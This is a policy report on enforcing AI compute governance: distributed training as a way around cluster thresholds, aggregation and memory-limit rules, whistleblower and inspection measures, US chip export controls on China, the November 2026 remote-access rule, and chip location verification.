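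To stop a single unregistered site from passing a training threshold, a regulator has to know how long a developer might keep training. Very long runs make little sense while the technology is improving, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better software and more money can overtake them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies a formula for the longest worthwhile run, in years:

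T = 1 / (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in investment)

At current growth rates, T is about 4.5 months. Rahman estimates that it would be about 740 days under a treaty that sharply slowed progress. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 21,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in 4.5 months, but only about 3,900 to do it in 740 days. A treaty that slowed AI progress this much would therefore need a cluster threshold about one-fifth as high, because evaders could train for longer.

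### What outsiders can see

Satellite images can show the construction of data centres and their power supplies, and a government can collect them without another country's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses such images to plan nuclear inspections. Infrared images can show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature day and night, as a data centre does when its chips run constantly. Its electricity use is then steady too, whereas that of most commercial buildings varies widely over the day. Customs records can reveal large shipments of chips and other components.

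None of these signs proves that a site is training AI. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Analysts may even confuse a data centre with another industrial building unless they can recognise its cooling equipment.

The signs also fade as sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces this change from 10,000 H100-equivalents (hardware with the processing rate of 10,000 H100s) down to 100. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 need about 7 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 5,600 homes. A hundred need only as much as 56 homes. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same kind of cooling equipment, and central chillers serve 19% of American commercial floor space. Somewhere in this range, though at no exact size, a data centre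 starts to look like an ordinary commercial building. Drones and aircraft can take more detailed pictures, but over foreign territory they need permission or must fly covertly.

### How training spreads over several sites

Small sites matter little if a developer can't combine them. In the usual method of training on many chips, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data. The copies exchange their changes after every step to stay identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

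Newer methods let each copy of the model train alone for many steps before it exchanges its changes with the others. The best known, DiLoCo, worked with up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut data traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of performance. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them. They still need at least as much total compute as before, but the chips no longer have to be in one place.

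Large AI companies have a different reason for using several sites, which is that it is hard to get enough electricity at one. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in several data centres, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt network that could train a model with 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. Rahman reports that the plan would link 23 data centres, which would use an average of more than 400 megawatts each. Sites that large would be easy to find, and a regulator would only need a rule that treats them as one cluster.

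Training over the public internet is much less advanced. The largest published run produced Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants could join and leave freely while the model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge, 67.1% against 65.6%, and lower on some tests of everyday reasoning. The comparison is loose because the two models were trained on different data.

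Other projects can look larger than they are. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, claims the largest training run over the internet because the model had 100 billion parameters, but his team stopped after two days to save money. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained a much smaller model for 40 days. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster.

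| Internet run | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 5% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6% |
| Pluralis-8B (*Agora*) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.3% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.007% |

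Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

### Whether this ends compute thresholds

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that spreading a training run over many sites could defeat rules based on size. His main example was a requirement for data centres to check the identity of large customers. Such a rule has to exempt small customers, so evaders can see from the threshold how much they can rent at each facility without a check. He expected decentralized training to improve because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it, including large companies short of electricity, universities with a few hundred chips each and Chinese developers under export controls. He also warned that attempts at control could push AI development out of sight, as happened with drugs in the War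 on Drugs.

Ball is more cautious in his text than in his title. After California's SB 1047 was vetoed in 2024, he wrote that nobody knew whether developers could split a training run between facilities with different owners or between different kinds of chips. Small runs have since been split in both ways, so the main remaining uncertainty is whether large runs can be too.

Rahman's simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could exceed the compute thresholds in current law using only sites too small to be covered by any proposed register, but the simulation extrapolates far beyond the published experiments.

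Epoch AI doubts that projects that train models over the internet will gather enough chips to match the leading companies this decade. The largest such training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models, and would need roughly five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest volunteer project of its kind. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A network that paid its members, as Bitcoin does, might become much larger.

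But an internet run can pass a fixed legal threshold without catching up with the frontier. If growth continued at 20-fold a year, the largest internet run would pass the European threshold about a year after Covenant-72B and the American states' threshold about nine months later. This projection is based on a few small projects, and the American threshold is well beyond what Folding@home could have reached in 100 days. Still, the projection suggests that legislators have less time than the comparison with the frontier implies.

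Spreading a run over many sites is also expensive, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and the run needs more compute to compensate. According to Epoch AI, moving from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern held, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. A developer is unlikely to buy that much extra compute to avoid California's reporting duties, but it might do so to avoid a ban on the model.

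Coordination is a weaker objection. Volunteers' machines fail or drop out, and some participants may submit bad work, but Epoch AI expects good engineering to overcome these problems. Regulators can easily find volunteer projects because they recruit in public, but there may be no single developer to fine. Covenant-72B had intermediaries that a regulator could approach, though. Participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage company, and software called a validator chose which updates to accept.

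The concentration of AI chips in relatively few large data centres is a stronger reason to keep thresholds, but Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. One percent of them, running at 40% utilisation, could perform 10^26 operations in 18 days. Even if spreading them over many sites made the run take six times as long, it would finish in less than four months.

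### Adding up linked sites

The laws on training runs already count operations wherever the developer performs them. A company that used a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations across 12 sites would still be a frontier developer under California law. Splitting the run does not exempt the company from the law, but it makes a violation harder to detect.

If a rule applies only to computing clusters above a certain size, a developer can lawfully avoid it by splitting training across smaller sites. President Biden's order counted only machines joined by a very fast network, so sites connected by ordinary internet links would not have formed one cluster. An aggregation rule closes this gap by adding up all the hardware that one developer controls or uses for the same model.

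A cloud company could count the chip-hours each customer rents and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold. Ansari notes that it could do this without looking at the customer's data or code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says it is relatively straightforward to detect a run split among one company's data centres. If the customer uses several companies, no single company sees the total. The companies would need a secure way to share records, and they might be reluctant to reveal commercial information or worry about breaking competition law.

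The companies also need to recognise training. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that adding up the records won't reveal a run if customers can disguise it. Aggregation is therefore most useful against customers who rent from a few cooperative companies, and much less useful against a developer that owns undeclared chips. Most of the burden falls on cloud companies, though their customers also lose some privacy.

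Bank reporting rules have faced a similar problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers try to avoid a report by making several smaller deposits, which is known as structuring. The law therefore requires banks to add up the transactions they know a customer has made on the same day. It also makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the customer earned the money lawfully. An AI law could do the same by adding up the hardware at linked sites and prohibiting anyone from splitting hardware to avoid registration. To enforce that prohibition, prosecutors would have to prove that a developer had used several sites for that purpose.

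There is little evidence that the banking rules work. Rahman says that anti-money-laundering investigators can detect structuring but gives no detection rate. Counting the people caught would not provide one, because the count leaves out those who went undetected. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that evasion of AI rules is likely to persist and that regulators and cloud companies would have to keep updating their methods.

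AI regulators have one advantage over bank regulators, because splitting a training run wastes compute, while splitting a deposit costs almost nothing. But banks all send their reports to one government agency, which can combine them. Cloud companies would need a similar agency before anyone could add up a customer's use across all of them.

### Limiting memory as well as speed

Rahman assesses several other measures. The ratings below are Rahman's judgements, not the results of trials.

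| Measure | Effect against non-state developers | Effect against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

Rahman recommends the first three and a register of chips, but rejects both internet measures. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so monitors can see how much data moves but not what it contains. Capping speeds would affect every household and business.

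Cluster thresholds have so far measured only processing speed. This is a weakness because a site's memory determines how large a model it can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman would therefore require a site to register if it exceeded either a processing limit or a memory limit. For a proposed treaty that would register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, the memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s.

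An evader who stayed below the memory limit would have to train a smaller model or divide a large one between sites, and both options waste compute. In Rahman's simulation, an evader under the limit needed about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP model cost about 50% more. The limit would not prevent evasion, but a larger operation needs more staff and purchases, which give investigators more chances to find it.

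Rahman calls the burden low because ordinary research workstations and a standard server with eight older chips would fall below the limit. But eight chips from a recent Nvidia system would exceed both limits by Rahman's own figures, so a university with one modern server might have to register. The same limits would probably have covered every participant in Covenant-72B, because each needed at least eight chips of that generation, but they would not have covered most contributors to the *Agora* run.

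Barnett suggests that if a memory limit proved insufficient, governments could require monitoring of smaller clusters. This would be more intrusive because it would apply to many more lawful owners.

### Whistleblowers, inspections and financial investigation

A distributed operation needs people to buy, install and repair equipment at many sites, and any of them might report it. If each worker independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 18% with 20 workers and 87% with 200. The real chance would be lower if most of them did not know what the machines were for.

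Governments could improve their odds of detecting violations by paying for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their tips lead to and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would apply this model to breaches of chip export controls. Rahman proposes a similar programme for unauthorised training runs.

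Offering whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty is a strong incentive only if the penalty is large. Under California's maximum of $1 million per violation, the reward would be $100,000–300,000, which may not compensate a well-paid engineer for a damaged career. The same share of a €600 million European fine would be €60–180 million. A reward programme costs honest companies very little and needs no new technology. It is much less effective against a foreign government, which can threaten its employees and keep them out of reach.

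Once a regulator has a lead, a short-notice inspection gives the operator little time to remove evidence. Inspecting one site can also expose the others in a distributed run, because the sites have to exchange updates. The United States and Russia set a precedent by inspecting each other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year under a treaty that took effect in 2011. Inspections between states depend on such an agreement, and a government may still refuse access to military sites.

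Random inspections would probably miss a training run spread over many sites. If a run used 100 out of 10,000 plausible buildings, 18 random visits would have about a 17% chance of reaching any of them. Inspectors need information from employees, suppliers or public records to choose the right buildings. They may also have to visit several at once, because newer training methods let a run continue after losing some of its sites. Inspections would occasionally disrupt honest operators and could expose their trade secrets.

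Financial investigators can find those leads, because a developer has to pay for its chips even if it spreads them over hundreds of buildings. They could add up purchases by related companies, compare them with the registered clusters and audit any firm that could not account for the difference. Rahman expects this to work well against private companies in market economies, where spending on a frontier-scale run would be hard to miss. Most of the cost would fall on the firms under investigation and the companies that sell the chips. A government funding its own secret programme is harder to investigate. Barnett adds that investigators may also fail to trace smuggled chips, because there is no formal record of who bought them.

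## Export controls and rented computing power

US export controls on AI chips are the largest real test so far of an AI rule with a narrow scope. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Biden administration announced the controls on October 7, 2022, to stop American companies from selling their best AI chips to China. Buyers cut off by the controls have strong reasons to get around them, and the US government has rewritten the rules several times in response to avoidance, smuggling and the renting of computing power.

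### Chips designed below the limits

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that had a processing performance of at least 4,800, in the units now called TPP, and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 at arithmetic but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

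Officials had expected slow connections to make large training runs less efficient, but the loss was small. BIS concluded that the permitted chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to The Republic of Agora (2025), which reproduces a CSIS report. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS relied too heavily on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do with many weaker chips.

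Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reports that BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023. Any data-centre AI chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it exchanged data, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800. BIS also began testing performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The lowest limits covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

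Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below both.

| Chip | TPP | Data exchanged with other chips (gigabytes per second) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
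| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

After the 2023 revision, Chinese buyers had to spend much more to get around the controls. The H800, which they could buy before the revision, did as much arithmetic as an H100, but they needed nearly seven of the later H20s to match one H100. If the purpose was to make large training runs more expensive, the revision partly achieved it, even though Nvidia had found a lawful way to keep selling.

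The H20 was much better at inference, because producing answers depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, and TPP measures neither. BIS closed this gap in 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20 too, but later let sales resume. The Indian Express article *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* lists the H20 among the chips Nvidia may sell to approved Chinese companies.

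### Smuggled chips

Researchers cannot sample the chips in Chinese data centres, so estimates of smuggling are rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to calculate a compliance rate from. Even the low figure is significant, because 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days if one developer had them all.

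Two analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's total AI compute. One added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud access, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need and got about 2.8 million. They didn't share their results until both had finished, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concedes that their errors may have cancelled out by chance. The agreement on the total also doesn't confirm the amount smuggled. If every smuggled chip were as fast as an H100, one year of smuggling at the think tank's median rate would be about 5% of the first estimate.

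Finished models can also provide evidence of which chips they were trained on. The Indian Express reports on a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China. According to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue reached a similar conclusion about models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group.

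If the method is reliable, regulators could use it to check any developer that publishes its model's parameters, without access to a data centre. However, it identifies the type of chip but not its location. A Chinese developer could have trained the same model on smuggled chips in China or on rented chips in Malaysia, so the patterns alone don't prove smuggling.

Prosecutors have won some cases. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Justice Department, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, far fewer than the median estimate for 2024.

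Export-control penalties fit the offence better than those in the state AI laws. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, and courts can send people to prison. In Becker's model, if a reseller makes a 30% profit on a shipment and risks only the maximum fine, a 15% chance of paying it is enough to deter the sale. It is unclear whether smugglers face even that chance, and many foreign resellers have no assets that an American court can seize.

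BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, without winning a criminal case. Business Standard reports that the Commerce Department has been criticised for not listing Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them. iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US trade restrictions, used A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

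Renting computing power was widely considered lawful because export law covered goods, software and technology sent abroad. Cloud computing power had not counted as an export for nearly twenty years, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. National Law Review (2026) attributes much of the growth in imports to data centres that sold computing services to China, and says some of the chips were probably diverted there.

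The amount of compute that Chinese companies rent is uncertain. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud companies don't publish the amount and, as far as its author knows, don't report it to the US government.

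The US government may have deliberately allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have restricted remote access through conditions on its chip export licences, but historically did not. Carnegie suggests that allowing remote access let the government observe Chinese companies, preserved business for American cloud providers and left the government able to threaten restrictions later. A cloud company can also end a customer's access, whereas a smuggled chip is very difficult to recover.

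The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. In November 2026, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. A very large data centre could meet that condition and still rent tens of thousands of chips to Chinese customers.

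### The licence trigger in the November 2026 rule

BIS extended the controls to rented compute with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". An interim final rule applies immediately, while the agency collects comments and considers changes. This one took effect on November 19, 2026, and BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

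An exporter has to work through the main test in several steps:

1. The shipment must contain advanced AI chips, servers that use them, or related software and technology.
2. It must be going to a data centre outside the United States, in any country.
3. The data centre must be one that "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'".
4. That access must be for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.
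5. The exporter must know this, or be aware that it is highly probable.

If all five conditions are met, the exporter needs a licence. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPPs. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to reach the threshold. According to a calculation in National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also exceed it, as would five Nvidia racks of 72 B200s each.

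This is a small amount of compute for a large AI company. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore restricts a Chinese customer's access long before it has rented enough chips at one site for a frontier training run. The cancelled AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send a customer more than twice as much compute each year without a licence.

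BIS appears to count all the affected companies at a site together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS counts the access these companies receive at one data centre or across linked data centres. If so, eight Chinese companies that each rented 100 H100s at the same site would together pass the trigger.

Linked data centres are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. They don't need a dedicated physical connection, because the rule also covers "digitally-linked infrastructure". A threshold on linked computing clusters would need this kind of aggregation rule. The rule is less clear about a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators. No operator alone would pass the trigger, and they might not know about each other. BIS could argue that the sites became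 linked if the customer used them to train one model, but the exporters would have had little chance of finding out.

The rule also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean company rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese company, the licence requirement would still apply. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply when the customer only provides AI models to such a company. That could be difficult for a data centre to check, since a customer might sell model access to thousands of businesses.

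### The older 50% test

BIS also reinterpreted a 2023 control on exports "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of the restricted countries. The agency now says the control always covered exports to a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. The older control and the new trigger cover different situations, as these examples with H100s show.

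| Chips in the data centre | Chips one Chinese company uses | Share | Aggregate TPP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Licence needed under the older control |
| 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 12.7 million | Licence needed under the new trigger |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 11.1 million | Neither test met |

The 50% test stops a Chinese company from taking over a small data centre, and the fixed trigger stops it from renting a large number of chips in a huge one.

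### Customer checks and the presumption of knowledge

A chip seller previously had to know only its own customer, but now it must also know who rents from that customer. The seller must collect the results of the data centre's "know your customer" checks and be able to give them to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the renter, so that a Chinese company cannot escape the rule by spinning off a subsidiary.

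This ownership test is less exact than the numerical trigger. The licence requirement refers to a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, but the instructions on customer checks also refer to control. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may therefore have adopted a broad view of what counts as a parent company. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a Singaporean company and appoints several of its directors, the seller might have to decide whether the investor controls the company, and careful lawyers could disagree about whether it does.

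If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. As with the EU's presumption about lead cartridges near wetlands, the government does not have to prove what somebody knew or intended. A seller can no longer protect itself by asking few questions, and a data centre that keeps its customers secret may be unable to buy chips.

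The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre starts providing compute above the trigger to the restricted companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale says this applies to whoever has the hardware, even an operator that took no part in importing it. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sellers must also warn recipients about the requirement when they ship without a licence.

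Data centres that already served these companies on a large scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. The rule refers to a "significant" volume of compute without defining "significant", which may mean more than the 12 million TPP trigger, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). An operator that fails to get a licence risks "future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that needs new Nvidia chips every year but less so to one that already has enough.

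### Five more countries and two exemptions

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries. It will review applications case by case and take account of how well each country controls exports and cooperates with the agency.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence. Their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report on the parties, products, quantities and dates. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company building an identical data centre there would need one. The exemption covers only the licence requirement for the five countries, so the rule on remote access would still apply if Microsoft's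 data centre provided Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP.

BIS has warned foreign governments that they may face consequences if they tolerate evasion. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible measures. BIS has too few inspectors to check every foreign data centre and needs help from local authorities, so these threats partly address the difficulty of enforcing the controls abroad.

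The rule on remote access exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese online retailer could rent any number of chips to choose which shoes to show its customers, as long as the system did nothing else and the supplier reported the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so someone has to check how the customer uses them. Katten also found a contradiction in the published rule. The introductory explanation says that data centres serving existing recommender systems need a licence after 90 days, but the legal text exempts such systems.

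Data centres inside the United States are a larger gap. The new rule does not restrict Chinese companies from renting chips in American data centres, because those chips have not left the country. Carnegie notes that BIS has few tools to restrict such access, and that even selling chips to a Chinese company's American subsidiary is not an export if the chips stay in the United States. Some rented computing may therefore move from Southeast Asia to the United States, where the government could observe it more easily but would have less power under export law to stop it.

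### The dispute over legal authority

Lawyers disagree about whether BIS had the authority to issue all of this rule. The agency had advised that computing services were outside its regulations because the provider did not send the customer any hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but the Senate has not.

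That history helps anyone who wants to challenge the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS apparently supported the bill because it thought it needed the extra power. The agency now claims much of that power under existing law.

BIS has the strongest legal basis for the part of the rule that requires a licence to export a chip because of how the buyer will use it, since a physical export takes place. Its basis is weaker when an operator in Malaysia rents chips it already owns to a new customer. BIS calls this a transfer within the country, but the chips neither move nor change owner. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licences for current services would lift.

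BIS's interpretation of the 2023 control is also controversial, because companies built data centres believing they could lawfully serve Chinese customers. The agency now says some of these arrangements broke the law from the start and encourages the companies to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable", and National Law Review describes the new interpretation as retroactive. Some companies may hide past business they would otherwise have disclosed if they fear punishment for conduct they thought was legal.

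How the rule was written has added to the doubts. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This does not make the rule invalid, but BIS must enforce it and may be less committed to a policy that other departments imposed.

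A new law would settle much of this. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that Congress should give BIS clear authority over rented compute, but says the Senate version of the bill defines cloud services too narrowly. The House and Senate versions will both lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes one first.

### Current sales to China

While BIS was tightening the rules on renting, it was allowing some direct sales. Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, remain banned for China. Since January 2026, however, BIS has considered applications to sell China the H200 and similar chips case by case. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory.

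Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on these exports. Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the quantity that goes to American customers for domestic use, and sales must not reduce the supply available to American buyers. The chips must also pass independent tests in the United States, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they enter the country for testing.

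The United States approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's AI chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation. Three weeks later, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

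China's government was also limiting the sales by withholding approval for large imports, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to AsiaOne, while several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. The chips in Hong Kong have more than a fifth as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates is available to all of China. If Beijing let them in, they would add more than four times as many chips as the median estimate for smuggling in 2024.

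The new rule on renting chips is stricter than the licensing policy on exporting them. A supplier needs a licence if a foreign data centre will rent Chinese companies more than 758 H100s, but the US government has already approved the delivery of thousands of H200s to individual Chinese companies. With 10,000 H200s at 40% utilisation, a developer could pass the European training threshold in about a month. Renting gives access to newer chips, which partly explains the stricter treatment. But to a government that wants to limit China's total compute, 800 rented H100s should matter less than 600,000 H200s.

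### Limited scale and persistent leaks

Supporters of the controls can point to a large gap in computing capacity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. American companies also spend more on data centres, so the controls are not the only explanation. But Chinese companies still seek American chips through expensive and uncertain routes, which suggests that domestic chips have not replaced them.

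The companies' reactions are further evidence. After BIS issued the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for foreign data centres. Companies may exaggerate the harm from a regulation they oppose, but Lau was speaking to investors, who do not normally welcome news that a product may be late.

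Critics can reply that Chinese developers kept producing competitive models during four years of controls. They had the A800 and H800 until 2023, the H20 for much of the time after that, and rented chips throughout. If remote access does supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026, it will be a very large gap in the controls that stayed open for years before the US government acted. The controls also gave Chinese buyers and Beijing a reason to support domestic chipmakers.

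Whether the export controls have worked depends on their aim. They appear to have made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies, which is a success if the aim was to slow those companies down. They have not kept Chinese developers from training advanced models, so they would have failed as an absolute ban. Nobody knows how much compute China would have had without the controls, and China's own import restrictions make the effect even harder to measure.

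Avoidance and displacement may have mattered more than smuggling. Nvidia could still sell a redesigned chip with the full processing speed of the H100, and Chinese companies could rent chips that the United States had never allowed them to buy.

The new rule may be easier to enforce than earlier controls because it puts pressure on a few chip suppliers that can easily find other customers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027. Kress said the company's total revenue would be unaffected because demand elsewhere is strong. If she is right, Nvidia has little to gain by ignoring a suspicious customer. A data centre built mainly to serve Chinese companies has far more to lose from compliance, and BIS will depend on its records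 to learn who uses the chips.

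## Checking where chips are

An exporter's paperwork can show that it delivered a chip to a data centre in Malaysia, but not whether the chip is still there a year later. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The agency can look for them through records and inspections, and chipmakers have begun to offer technical checks.

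### Sales records and registries

A sales record identifies the first buyer and delivery address, which helps little if the buyer is a front for someone else. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. One of them co-founded Super Micro. If the charges are true, the first sales would have looked like ordinary exports to the region.

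A chip registry would continue the record after the first sale. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a central list of each chip's serial number, its buyer and the place or country where the buyer uses it. Mobile phones are a precedent, since each phone has a unique number and networks can refuse service if that number is on a list of stolen phones.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Its *Tracking AI Chips* suggests BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Suppliers must now send BIS monthly reports on chips for American companies in five countries, which will give it some of this information. A registry would also have to identify each chip and record later sales.

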